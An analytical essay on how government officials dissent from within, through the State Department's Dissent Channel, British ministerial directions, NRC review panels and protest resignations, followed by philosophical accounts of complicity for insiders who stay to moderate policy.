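In the spring of 1970, about 250 State Department employees, 50 of them diplomats, signed a statement opposing the American attack on Cambodia. It leaked to the press. President Nixon wanted to fire the signers, but the department resisted and they kept their jobs, according to Kopp, a former diplomat. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* reports that the department declared in February 1971 that officers could submit dissenting statements without penalty, and formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972. Part of the aim was to prevent leaks. William Macomber, the official behind the reform, said the right of dissent was very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house".

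The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) allows any US citizen employed by the department or by USAID, the foreign aid agency, to send a dissent message. Contractors, retired staff and foreign employees are not eligible. The message must be about foreign policy, and the writer should try the ordinary routes first. The writer does not need a supervisor's approval, and an ambassador must forward the message promptly even if he disagrees with it.

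A dissent message goes to the Policy Planning Staff in the secretary of state's office, which gives copies to the secretary and a few other senior people. The staff's director must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Nobody may punish the writer, reveal her identity to outsiders or hold the message against her in a performance review. Officials who do can lose their jobs. But the department does not have to suspend the policy while it considers her objection.

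### How often diplomats use it

*Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) reported 123 Dissent Channel messages between 1971 and late 1984. Some later accounts wrongly give this as the total up to 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) puts the total at more than 200 by 1995. Berndt and Holzer count 404 in the State Department's retired files, and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service staff in 2017, so this average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 employees.

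The channel was busiest in 1977, when Jimmy Carter became president. Bird gives 28 messages for that year, Kashkett's *On Dissent and Disloyalty* (2005) gives 32, and Berndt and Holzer give 33. Carter's administration was more welcoming to dissent, but as many as a dozen of the messages came from Arthur Purcell, a labour specialist in Melbourne who used the channel because his embassy would not forward his ordinary reports. By 1983 the annual number had fallen to five.

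The head of the Foreign Service's personnel system told Bird that the decline might be a sign of success, since diplomats could disagree in ordinary memos and meetings. The chairman of the Open Forum, a staff body that monitored the channel, blamed fear of retribution. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell from the number of messages which is right.

### What became of the messages

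The first famous dissent message came in April 1971 from staff at the American consulate in Dhaka, who protested the US government's silence while the Pakistani army killed Bengali civilians. Nixon, who was secretly using Pakistan as a go-between with China, ignored them. The administration recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed the message.

Diplomats have had more success on smaller matters. One in Panama sent a message asking for signs to warn American travellers about a dangerous highway, and the signs went up. Another, in Geneva, objected to a rule requiring American delegations to oppose all new spending by UN bodies. After a fight among senior officials, the diplomat won an exception that let the US ambassador to the UN authorise particular votes.

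Bird also describes a message that nearly reversed an important decision. Under Carter, junior diplomats at the UN wrote to argue against voting to seat the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's representatives. A senior colleague disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a hearing, and helped redraft the message. They persuaded the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, but the officials in the department's East Asia bureau, who ran the policy and were closer to him, persuaded him back again.

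The best-known claim of success on a major policy concerns a leaked 1992 message about Bosnia. The Congressional Research Service notes that people have credited it as an impetus to the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995. But the accords came three years after the message, and the Srebrenica massacre and a NATO bombing campaign preceded them that same year. The message may have prepared some officials to change their minds, but we can't separate its effect from the war's. The memo that Eric Rubin and his colleagues sent in 1993 made no visible impression on the secretary of state.

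In 2016, 51 diplomats sent a message calling for the United States to use more military force in Syria. The message leaked, and the secretary of state, John Kerry, met several of them. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a study of six agencies by a Washington watchdog group, cites press reports that he sympathised with their case. The policy stayed the same. An official who persuades the secretary of state still has to persuade the president. The Syria message also shows that dissenters do not always want restraint, so giving them more influence would not necessarily make policy milder.

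In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a dissent message against President Trump's order barring citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. The message spread online and leaked almost immediately. Trump's press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go". The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the message changed the policy. Federal courts blocked the order within days, so their rulings probably did more than the message to bring about the order's later revisions.

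Kopp thinks that a message with so many signatures is sure to leak, which makes it a public political statement, and that leaks destroy the trust that confidential advice depends on. That may be true, but a confidential message from one person is very easy to ignore.

In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell the following month, and the Wall Street Journal then reported the warning. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Senate that he read dissent messages and "factored what I read and heard into my thinking". But the day after the message was dated, the administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces. It must have been planning the flights already, so it is unclear whether the warning changed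 anything.

More than 700 people signed a March 2025 dissent cable that opposed the dismantling of USAID and urged the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to unfreeze foreign aid, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. The diplomats' union gave ten officers an award for the cable. Parkhomenko (2026), in *Defending Development*, credits them with prompting inquiries in Congress, though an award profile is weak evidence of that. One of the ten, Eric Burkett, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that he was proud of the effort "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

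NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID* reported that the diplomats had filed their letter through the dissent channel, but Andrea Capellán said that Rubio had publicly denied that it existed. If Capellán is right, the diplomats did not get even the acknowledgement that the rules promise as a minimum.

The channel still formally exists, and State Department rules revised in January 2026 mention it. The department does not publish usage figures, so outsiders usually learn of a message only when somebody leaks it. In December 2025 the union said the Foreign Service was in crisis and, according to The Foreign Service Journal, asked Congress to protect diplomats from political retaliation. Another award winner spoke of "fear, repression, and surveillance". These are the views of a union and a dissenter, but they suggest that diplomats are unlikely to have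 become more willing to use the channel.

### Reprisals

Purcell received the lowest performance rating of his career, and a new ambassador asked the department to transfer him. He took early retirement at the end of 1977. A grievance board later ruled that the embassy had penalised him for using the channel and removed the poor ratings from his file. The board refused to reprimand the two ambassadors involved because they were political appointees and had no personnel files in which to record a reprimand.

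POGO describes a similar outcome in Ireland. In 1994 the American ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the IRA. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation and the secretary of state reprimanded Smith, but she kept her post.

The historian Hannah Gurman writes in The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* that the department dismissed remarkably few dissenters and promoted many. Thomas Boyatt lost his job as head of the Cyprus desk within days of dissenting in 1974, but later served twice as an ambassador. But the Foreign Service dismisses diplomats who go too long without promotion, and promotion depends on getting good assignments. A supervisor can therefore damage a dissenter's career by quietly preferring someone else for an assignment,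 and the dissenter would struggle to prove it.

### The British ministerial direction

The civil servant who heads a British government department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper, outside the department's legal powers, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a ministerial direction, which is a written order to go ahead. The official then has to carry it out, but the minister takes responsibility, and the government normally publishes the letters.

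In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the head of the Home Office, wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, saying he had too little evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others and so be good value for money. Patel directed him to proceed, and the scheme went ahead until the courts obstructed it. Rycroft's objection was public from the start. Ministers may also drop or change some plans to avoid receiving such a letter, though this would be hard to see from outside.

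An official who requests a direction can hold up spending until the minister issues one, which the Dissent Channel does not allow. But only the most senior official can request one, and only about spending. The procedure gives her no grounds to object to a policy that is cruel but cheap, lawful and workable.

Junior British officials have much less power. In May 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, questioning Britain's arms sales to Israel and its possible complicity in Israel's actions in Gaza. The BBC reported that the department's two most senior civil servants replied that if staff disagreed profoundly, their ultimate recourse was to resign, which was "an honourable course". The Foreign Office said that staff had ways to raise concerns. Still, the reply is close to the old doctrine of "obey or resign", and an official who hoped to stay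 and change the policy would find little encouragement in it.

### The nuclear regulator's review panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its procedure for "differing professional opinions" in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC has to investigate whether a dissenter is right, whereas the State Department only has to hear her and reply.

The commission's directive, NRC (2023), lets any employee or contractor challenge an established technical, legal or policy position. A panel of people who know the subject reviews the objection. POGO reports that panels normally had at least three members, drawn where possible from outside the chains of command involved, and that one was chosen from names the objector suggested. The panel first agreed with all sides on a summary of the dispute, then examined documents and interviewed staff. A senior manager decides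 the case and must explain the decision in writing. An employee can appeal and can ask the NRC to publish the file. A separate procedure covers disagreements that arise before the agency has settled its position.

These reviews sometimes change things. In 2019 an employee lost a case about reactor fuel, appealed, and got the agency to clarify its policies. But good procedure did not remove the fear of reprisal. In a 2016 survey of people who had used the process, every respondent reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but such a result would discourage anyone thinking of filing.

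The reviews were also slow. Until recently the NRC aimed to finish each one in 135 business days and often took longer. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days in March 2026 and now ranks objections by their importance to safety. Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, says reviews will be just as thorough. The agency had tried the faster approach on only two cases, both under the procedure for unsettled positions, and they averaged 7.5 days. Those cases provide little evidence of whether a panel can properly examine a difficult objection within 21 business days.

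Foreign ministries could copy only part of this design. Engineers can investigate whether a reactor is safe, but no panel of experts can settle whether a country should go to war or give foreign aid. A panel could still check the factual claims behind such a decision, such as how long the Afghan government was likely to survive.

### Whether a channel makes staying worthwhile

Berndt and Holzer argue that even messages that failed at the time influenced how leaders later thought about the same problem. They are well placed to know, since Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel. They also have some reason to defend the channel, and the recent messages they credit with changing policy are still classified.

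Gurman sees the channel mainly as a way to contain dissent. In her view, it let the department officially encourage disagreement while reducing the risk that diplomats would denounce the policy in public. Macomber's wish to keep dissent inside the department supports her reading of the channel's purpose. Its effect is harder to show, because we cannot count the leaks and resignations that would have happened without it.

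Both views may be right, since a message can both inform a leader and relieve the pressure on him. Boyatt thought the channel helped "defuse the inevitable tensions" over policy. He had kept his own dissent on Cyprus inside the department, and wrote after retiring that he had been "haunted by that decision since". When a House committee demanded his memo in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other people's.

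For an official who opposes a policy that matters to the president, the Dissent Channel is a poor reason to stay. Among the messages on major policies whose outcomes are known, only the one on Bosnia can plausibly be credited with helping to change the policy, and even that is open to dispute. The classified files may contain more successes, but she cannot base her decision on them. She has more reason to hope the channel will work if she is objecting to a practical mistake that nobody powerful is committed to.

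Filing a dissent can also reduce a moderating insider's influence elsewhere, because it reveals how much disagreement she has been hiding. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the channel over Iraq, advised a colleague against it unless "this is the issue of her career". That is sensible career advice, but an insider who follows it could fall into the effectiveness trap, waiting for an issue big enough to justify the risk.

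Some channels give an official much better reasons to stay than others. The most valuable feature is probably a reviewer who did not make the policy and has the power to change it. Hearing the objection before the decision takes effect matters nearly as much. At NASA, managers usually put a contested decision on hold, and a manager who goes ahead anyway must accept responsibility for the risk. A published reply with reasons would let outsiders judge whether anyone took the objection seriously.

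Dissent channels don't help much if officials are afraid to use them. A study for the NRC, cited by POGO, found that the commitment of an agency's leaders was arguably the most important factor. An official can judge that commitment partly by what happened to the last few people who dissented, and to anyone who punished them.

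## What resigning in protest achieves in the United States and Britain

An official whose objections inside the government fail can resign in protest, telling the public why, or resign quietly, without criticising anyone. The argument for staying assumes that she would achieve less by leaving. George Ball believed this, and predicted that people would forget his resignation within a day. Some resignations have achieved far more than Ball expected of his, but many have changed nothing.

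### What protesting does to a career

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations from the American and British governments. They counted an official as a protester if he criticised the government publicly, under his own name, from six months before he resigned to two years after. Shapiro (1976) reports their main figures in *Book Review*.

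| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8 percent of the Americans who resigned in protest ever returned to government at any level, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. In Britain, those who resigned in protest did slightly better than those who left quietly.

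Weisband and Franck's explanation is that a British minister has a political base of his own. He sits in Parliament and keeps his seat when he resigns, as the Institute for Government's *Ministers resigning from government* confirms. An American cabinet secretary can't sit in Congress, so he loses his platform along with his job. Weisband and Franck also blamed an American ethic of "team play" that punishes people who break ranks. They proposed a constitutional amendment requiring presidents to choose their cabinets from members of Congress, who would keep their seats.

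Shapiro doubts that anyone can draw such conclusions from the figures. A protester might fail to return because he had protested, because his party lost power, or because he no longer wanted a government job. A quiet resigner might have left on principle or because he was tired of Washington. Shapiro also notes that British quiet resigners returned about twice as often as American ones, so protest can't explain the whole difference between the countries. The American sample of protesters may also have been small. The figures of 3 percent and 11.8 percent would match one and four people out of 34, and in a group that size a few appointments could have changed the result.

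These figures about careers may explain why so few American officials protest, but they don't show whether protesting changes policy. Weisband and Franck thought every protest resignation was good for public debate, even if the policy survived or the protester was wrong about it. Shapiro replies that a resigner wants to justify himself and may give a slanted account. A president who can't answer without revealing secrets may then attack the resigner instead of his argument.

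Shapiro also cites Thomas Jefferson as an example of what an official who resigns quietly can do. Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without openly criticising the president. He had already been working behind the scenes to build an opposition party, and he later led it to victory over the policies he disliked, which few officials are in a position to do.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

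In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, who was demanding tapes of Nixon's conversations. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, then dismissed Cox and stayed in his post. Journalists called these events the Saturday Night Massacre.

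Weisband and Franck praised Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who left, but Shapiro thinks the story is more complicated. Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House press Cox to accept compromises that would have limited his access to evidence. He refused to dismiss Cox because he had promised a Senate committee not to do so without cause. Bork also opposed the dismissal and considered resigning. He later told a congressional subcommittee that the White House had made up its mind, and that he doubted any of the department's senior officials would have stayed if he had left too. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both told him that if he dismissed Cox, he should stay on to give the department some continuity.

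The resignations did not save Cox's job. But Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to give up the tapes and accept a new special prosecutor, and with first moving the House Judiciary Committee towards an impeachment investigation. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Cox's dismissal was itself shocking. Still, Congress, which had the power to remove the president, now knew that his two most senior law officers would rather leave than carry out his order.

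Bork kept Cox's team of prosecutors at work and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it, under guidelines that let Jaworski pursue the case. Shapiro considers this a vital contribution, and Bork had better reasons for staying than most insiders. He had a specific job to do, and two colleagues with no reason to flatter him had told him it was worth doing. But his defence depends on the prediction that the department would otherwise have collapsed, which nobody can check. If every senior official had refused, Nixon might have had to back down.

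Bork's contribution also depended on the men who left. Nixon had wanted to get rid of the special prosecutor, and he probably accepted a new one only because of the public anger that followed. So it may have been best that two prominent people resigned and a third stayed to keep the investigation going. An official who cites this case as a reason to stay should check that somebody else is protesting.

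### Robin Cook and Clare Short

Two British cabinet ministers opposed Tony Blair's policy on Iraq in 2003. Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons and a former foreign secretary, resigned on 17 March, the day before MPs voted on whether to go to war. Clare Short, the international development secretary, had called Blair reckless and threatened to resign, but she stayed in the hope of influencing Iraq's reconstruction. She resigned in May, saying that Blair had broken his assurances to her about the role of the United Nations.

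Neither resignation changed the policy. In *Boris Johnson*, a study of ministerial resignations, Walker says plainly that Cook's did not. The History of Parliament's *Cabinet resignations* adds that his departure highlighted the case against the war and greatly improved his reputation. Cook resigned at a very good time to influence MPs, who were about to vote on the war. But most of the Conservative opposition supported it, so Blair could win the vote even with a large rebellion in his own party.

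Short had a sensible reason to stay, because somebody would have to rebuild Iraq whether or not the invasion was right. But she was valuable to Blair mainly before the vote, when losing a second cabinet minister might have encouraged more of his MPs to rebel. By the time she resigned in May, the invasion had already happened and he no longer needed her. Leaving with Cook would probably not have stopped the invasion, but it was her last chance to damage Blair politically by resigning.

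### The fall of Boris Johnson

By the summer of 2022 Boris Johnson had survived several scandals as prime minister. The police had fined him over a party held during the Covid restrictions, and he had tried to change parliamentary rules to protect an MP who had broken them. Then a retired civil servant revealed that Johnson had known about sexual misconduct allegations against Chris Pincher when he made Pincher deputy chief whip, a job that includes looking after MPs' welfare. Johnson had denied knowing. Walker counts 61 resignations from the government between 5 and 7 July, including unpaid parliamentary aides and trade envoys. The Institute for Government counts 30 ministers over five days. Johnson began appointing replacements, but on 7 July he resigned as party leader.

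Johnson had already survived four separate resignations from the government between January and June that year, mostly over the parties. On 6 June he won a confidence vote among Conservative MPs by 211 to 148, and the party's rules barred another for a year. The mass resignation got round this rule because Johnson needed people to run the departments and had to find nearly all of them among his own party's MPs. According to Prospect, one department lost all but one of its ministers.

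Walker found 25 different reasons for resigning in the resigners' letters and statements. The main ones were that the government could no longer function, that the party was heading for electoral disaster, and that the writers' own integrity was at stake. Only 31 percent asked Johnson to resign, and 42 percent of the letters avoided criticising him directly. Walker warns against taking the letters at face value, since the writers knew that constituents, journalists and possible future leaders would read them. Some wrote so much about their achievements that their letters resembled job applications.

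About a third of the writers explained why they had not resigned sooner, and their reasons sound much like those of insiders who stay in order to moderate. Many had given Johnson the benefit of the doubt, hoping he would change. James Cartlidge, a justice minister, felt "duty bound to remain in post" while the criminal courts were in difficulty. Others cited the war in Ukraine, the pandemic or the economy, and a few admitted that they enjoyed their jobs. Walker suggests that fear of reprisals and attachment to status also kept people in place.

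The war and the trouble in the courts continued in July, but by then Johnson's office had been caught in a lie and colleagues were leaving. Will Quince, the children's minister, had repeated the false assurances about Pincher in interviews. The earlier reasons for staying may have been sincere, but ministers abandoned them very quickly once leaving became easier.

It is unclear how far each resignation caused the next. Johnson blamed a herd instinct. Walker says the apparent order of departures fits an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, as one would expect if resignations were contagious. But he could not obtain exact times to test this, and only one letter mentioned anyone else's resignation. The ministers had also all heard the same news about Pincher, so some would have left at about the same time without influencing one another.

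The ministers who resigned forced Johnson out but could not choose his successor. Rishi Sunak, the second cabinet minister to resign, lost the leadership election to Liz Truss, who had stayed in the cabinet. Her economic policies alarmed the financial markets, and she had to resign after 44 days. Sunak then became prime minister.

### British resigners who came back in 2026

Something similar happened more slowly to Keir Starmer. Four junior ministers and the health secretary, Wes Streeting, resigned after bad results in local and devolved elections (Institute for Government, 2026). The defence secretary, John Healey, and a junior defence minister, Al Carns, resigned in June over military spending. Starmer then announced that he would step down. City AM's *As it happened* also mentions policy U-turns and a scandal, so the resignations were only part of the reason.

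When Andy Burnham took over in July, he brought back several of those who had resigned, as the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* describes. Streeting became defence secretary. Miatta Fahnbulleh, who had resigned as a junior minister in May, entered the cabinet as energy secretary, according to Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*.

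Healey did best of all, as Burnham put him in charge of the Treasury. In his resignation letter, quoted in Novara Media's *Defence Secretary Resigns Saying Spending Plans ‘Fall Well Short’* (2026), he had complained that the Treasury was unwilling to pay for the country's defence. PBS observed that he would now have to find that money himself.

These ministers' return fits the pattern Weisband and Franck described, but it came quickly because the prime minister they had left fell within weeks. Anneliese Dodds had resigned alone as development minister in February 2025 over Starmer's cuts to foreign aid. Starmer was secure at the time, and the cuts went ahead.

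### Resignations in Trump's first term

American officials who resign have no seat in Congress to return to, yet Clark found that more than a hundred resigned on principle during Trump's first term. Fifty-five were full-time employees, and Trump's administration had appointed about half of them. The rest held part-time posts, mostly on advisory boards. Clark thinks the total is much higher than under earlier presidents, though she knows of no comparable list for their terms.

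She identifies three purposes in their letters and articles. Some officials resigned to avoid taking part in a particular action. The senior American diplomat in Beijing, for example, left because he would have had to deliver formal notice that the United States was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Most wanted to dissociate themselves from Trump's policies or remarks. Others had concluded that staying was futile, including ten of the twelve members of a national parks advisory board, who quit because the Interior Department would not meet them.

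A resignation can serve any of these purposes without changing the policy. The diplomat in Beijing never delivered the notice, but the United States withdrew anyway. Many of those who resigned held posts the president could easily do without. Six members of a presidential council on HIV left in June 2017, saying they would be more effective outside. Six months later Trump dismissed all the remaining members. Twenty-three of his appointees, including two cabinet secretaries, resigned after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but by then he had only two weeks left in office.

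Officials achieved more by threatening to resign together. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders told President George W. Bush that they would resign if he renewed a surveillance programme they had found to be illegal, and he changed the programme to comply with the law. In January 2021 Trump planned to dismiss the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and use the department to overturn the election he had lost. The department's political appointees threatened to resign together, and he backed down.

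A threat to resign has an advantage over a resignation, because the president can still avoid the damage by changing course. Once people have left, the damage is done and he may as well go ahead. In both cases he also needed that particular department's cooperation, which would have been of little use after a mass walkout. Clark suggests that a group threat can create options where there were none before.

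This is a good argument for staying, since nobody who resigned in 2017 could have joined the 2021 threat to resign. But it is easy to abuse, because an official can tell herself for years that she is saving her resignation for the right moment, which is the effectiveness trap again. The argument works only if she would resign when that moment came and enough colleagues would resign with her.

### Protest resignations in 2025 and 2026

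Hagan Scotten was one of several prosecutors who resigned in February 2025 rather than drop the case against Eric Adams, New York's mayor. The others included Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, and two acting heads of Justice Department units in Washington, according to Time. The department found other lawyers to file the motion to dismiss. In April 2025 the judge dismissed the charges permanently, although the department had wanted to be able to revive them. Scotten's resignation letter had warned that the government could use that ability to control an elected official. The resignations made this objection prominent, but the judge might have reached the same decision without them.

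The watchdog group CREW, in *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, counted 72 officials from 13 agencies who left publicly because they believed their superiors had asked them to break the law or their oaths. Lawyers were still leaving in October 2026, when John Murdock quit the Interior Department after 18 years in its legal office. Raw Story's *Conservative lawyer furiously resigns from Trump admin over 'glaring legal flaws'* (2026) reports that he accused the administration of an "assault on the rule of law".

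Such departures put little pressure on a government that wants experienced staff to leave. The administration was offering employees deferred resignation, under which they agreed to leave but stayed on the payroll for some months. According to Time, a senior ethics official accepted the offer after the Justice Department tried to reassign him. By September 2025, at least a third of the department's senior career leaders had reportedly left, for various reasons, according to a Just Security tracker (2025).

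Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, was a Trump loyalist whom the administration presumably wanted to keep. In March 2026 he resigned over the war with Iran, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Al-Monitor's *MAGA split emerges in Trump's base as Joe Kent resigns* (2026) calls him the first Senate-confirmed official to leave in protest in Trump's second term. The response was much as Shapiro would have predicted. Zeale reports that the White House accused Kent of making false claims, and the Speaker of the House said Kent had not been in the relevant briefings. Voters could not check who was right about the intelligence.

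### When leaving works

An official can have good reason to resign even if it will achieve nothing. Dobel, in later work that Walker uses, gives three grounds for resigning, which are that an official can no longer keep the promises that come with her office, can no longer do the job competently, or can no longer be effective in it. Richardson resigned on the first ground, since he could not both obey Nixon and keep his word to the Senate. The members of the parks board had lost any chance of being effective. An official who stayed in order to moderate a government should resign on that same ground once she has lost her influence, whether or not anybody notices.

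When officials resign to change a policy, how hard they are to replace matters more than how many leave. Two resignations shook Nixon because they came from the top of the department he was using. The 72 officials on CREW's list were spread across 13 agencies, and the president could look for successors anywhere in the country. Johnson could choose replacements only from his own MPs, and dozens of them resigned from his government in three days.

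She also has to choose when to resign. Benjamin Wittes argued in 2016 that officials should not resign merely because they expected abuses, since resigning over a specific illegal order would do more to rouse the public. He was probably right, but waiting for a specific order can leave very little time. The best moment is usually after the government has shown what it intends and before it has acted, as when the Justice Department's leaders confronted Trump in January 2021. Short did not resign until two months after the decision she might have influenced.

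People can't act on an official's objection until they hear it. Richard Barker stepped down as the US attorney for eastern Washington in July 2025. According to the Revolving Door Project, he explained only the following March that he had left after investigating possible conspiracy charges against people who had protested against immigration enforcement. Weisband and Franck would count him as a protester because he spoke within two years, but for the first eight months his resignation looked like any other change of job.

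Even a well-timed public resignation needs somebody with the power and the will to respond. Congress had both in 1973, and so did Conservative MPs in 2022. Cook spoke to a Parliament that could have kept Britain out of Iraq, but most MPs didn't want to. Kent's party controlled Congress, and its leader in the House sided with the president. An official should therefore ask who could stop the policy and what they would learn from her resignation. If they already know everything and have decided to do nothing, her resignation is unlikely to change their minds.

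The effect of a resignation does not depend on whether the resigner is right. Healey wanted more military spending, and Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, resigned because the president was withdrawing troops from Syria. Hatier, in *Should our principles always guide our actions?*, argues that politicians should exercise political judgement before they consider resigning, including asking whether their principles are sound and whether anyone else would do the job better.

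A moderating insider who has asked those questions and still wants to resign should first find out whether her colleagues would join her in threatening to do so. She may matter less than she thinks. Lord Randolph Churchill resigned as chancellor of the exchequer in 1886 because the war secretary would not cut military spending. Some historians think he believed that the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, could not do without him. Salisbury accepted his resignation, and Churchill never held high office again.

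## Complicity and compromise: how much of the wrong the moderating insider shares

An official who stays because her resignation would change nothing still has to draft, sign or enforce the policy she opposes. If the policy is wrong, she may share in the wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit in a wrong committed mainly by someone else. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds her accountable if she intentionally took part, whatever difference she made. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat blame as a matter of degree and argue that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right thing to do.

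### Taking part without making a difference

One of Kutz's main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers militarily pointless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm killed tens of thousands of people. None of the airmen made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, but Kutz thinks each is accountable. His principle, as Pauer-Studer quotes it in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), is that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, "independently of the actual difference I make".

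Kutz bases complicity on a person's intention to do her part in something a group does together. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, both can say "we had a picnic". Similarly, an official on a drafting team can say she wrote the exemptions, but she also has to say "we wrote the law".

Someone can be accountable in this sense without deserving punishment. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about Kutz's book, the airmen owe things like regret, memory and self-scrutiny. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care what had happened because he had no effect on the number of deaths.

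Kutz also discusses people who describe their work too narrowly. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project. The same reply applies to an official who says she only works on the exemptions to a law, because there can be no exemptions without the law.

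Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since a skilled self-deceiver could live comfortably with Miriam's excuse. She would instead ask whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. A basketball player can commit fouls, but he can't reject the rules of basketball and still be a basketball player. By this test, an official whose desk exists to exclude a minority cannot coherently describe her job as protecting it, even if she sincerely believes she does.

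Kutz's principle therefore applies to the moderating insider, but it doesn't show how her share of the wrong compares with a zealot's. Luban points out that Kutz's book doesn't discuss people who join a wrongful enterprise to soften it. Kutz does accept that participants may deserve different responses, for instance because some would prefer parts of the project to fail.

### Kinds of involvement in the Rwandan refugee camps

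In a short summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or might help, to cause someone else's wrong. People who carry out the wrong together are "co-principals", which is worse than being complicit. People whose conduct could not have affected the wrong are not complicit, though they may be blameworthy in other ways.

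Lepora and Goodin's main test case is humanitarian work in the refugee camps around Rwanda after the genocide of 1994. More than two million people had fled the country. The defeated army and militias that had carried out the killing took over the camps and used the civilians there as human shields. Lepora and Goodin sort the people and organisations around the camps by how they were involved in this abuse.

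| Kind of involvement | What it means | Example from the camps |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operating, as a co-principal | Adopting the plan and doing part of the wrong itself | Journalists who broadcast the militias' propaganda |
| Collaborating | Going along with the wrongdoer's plan | The government of Zaire, which let the army in with heavy weapons |
| Conniving | Tacitly allowing the wrong | A nurse who said she closed her eyes and treated people |
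| Condoning | Excusing or forgiving the wrong | A US ambassador who wanted the army's leaders to share power in Rwanda |
| Consorting | Keeping company with the wrongdoers | Perhaps some of the refugees |
| Plain complicity | Knowingly contributing in some other way | The aid organisations |

Conniving, condoning and consorting count as complicity only if they contribute to the wrong. A civil servant who drafts an order she opposes is usually collaborating, because she adapts her work to someone else's plan. A colleague who knows about the order and keeps quiet may be conniving.

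The aid organisations did not share the army's aims, but they knew it would divert some of their supplies. The UN refugee agency asked for lists of people who should receive food, and militia leaders wrote them. When the agency hired 300 people to improve security, it let the camp leadership choose them. But cholera was killing refugees in huge numbers in July 1994, and leaving would have meant abandoning them. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the medical help was right at the height of the epidemic, because its benefits outweighed the wrong of strengthening the army. They think an organisation should refuse to help when its complicity would do more harm than its aid does good. An organisation that was right to enter a camp during an epidemic could therefore be wrong to stay once the emergency had passed.

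Like these organisations, a moderating insider knows about the wrong but does not share its purpose. But the case of an official who drafts a cruel law is harder to defend than that of an aid worker, whose main task was to treat the sick and who helped the army only as a side effect. The official's task is itself a contribution to the wrong, and she does good only by doing it differently.

### The formula

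Lepora and Goodin say that blame for an act of complicity depends on four factors:

- **Badness:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** how freely the person acted, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that it was wrong.
- **Contribution:** how much she did, or might have done, to bring the wrong about.
- **Shared purpose:** how far she wanted what the principal wrongdoer wanted.

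A blog post, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula in symbols, where CB is the blame for complicity and the other letters stand for the four factors:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Suppose badness (BF) runs from 0 to 10, responsibility (RF) and contribution (CF) from 0 to 1, and shared purpose (SP) from 0 to 5. A lawyer freely and knowingly helps to draft a law with a badness of 8. Her responsibility is 1, her contribution is 0.5 and she shares none of the law's purpose, so her score is (1 × 8 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 4. A colleague who does the same work but fully believes in the law scores 4 + 5 = 9. If someone forces the lawyer to write at gunpoint, her responsibility and her score are both 0.

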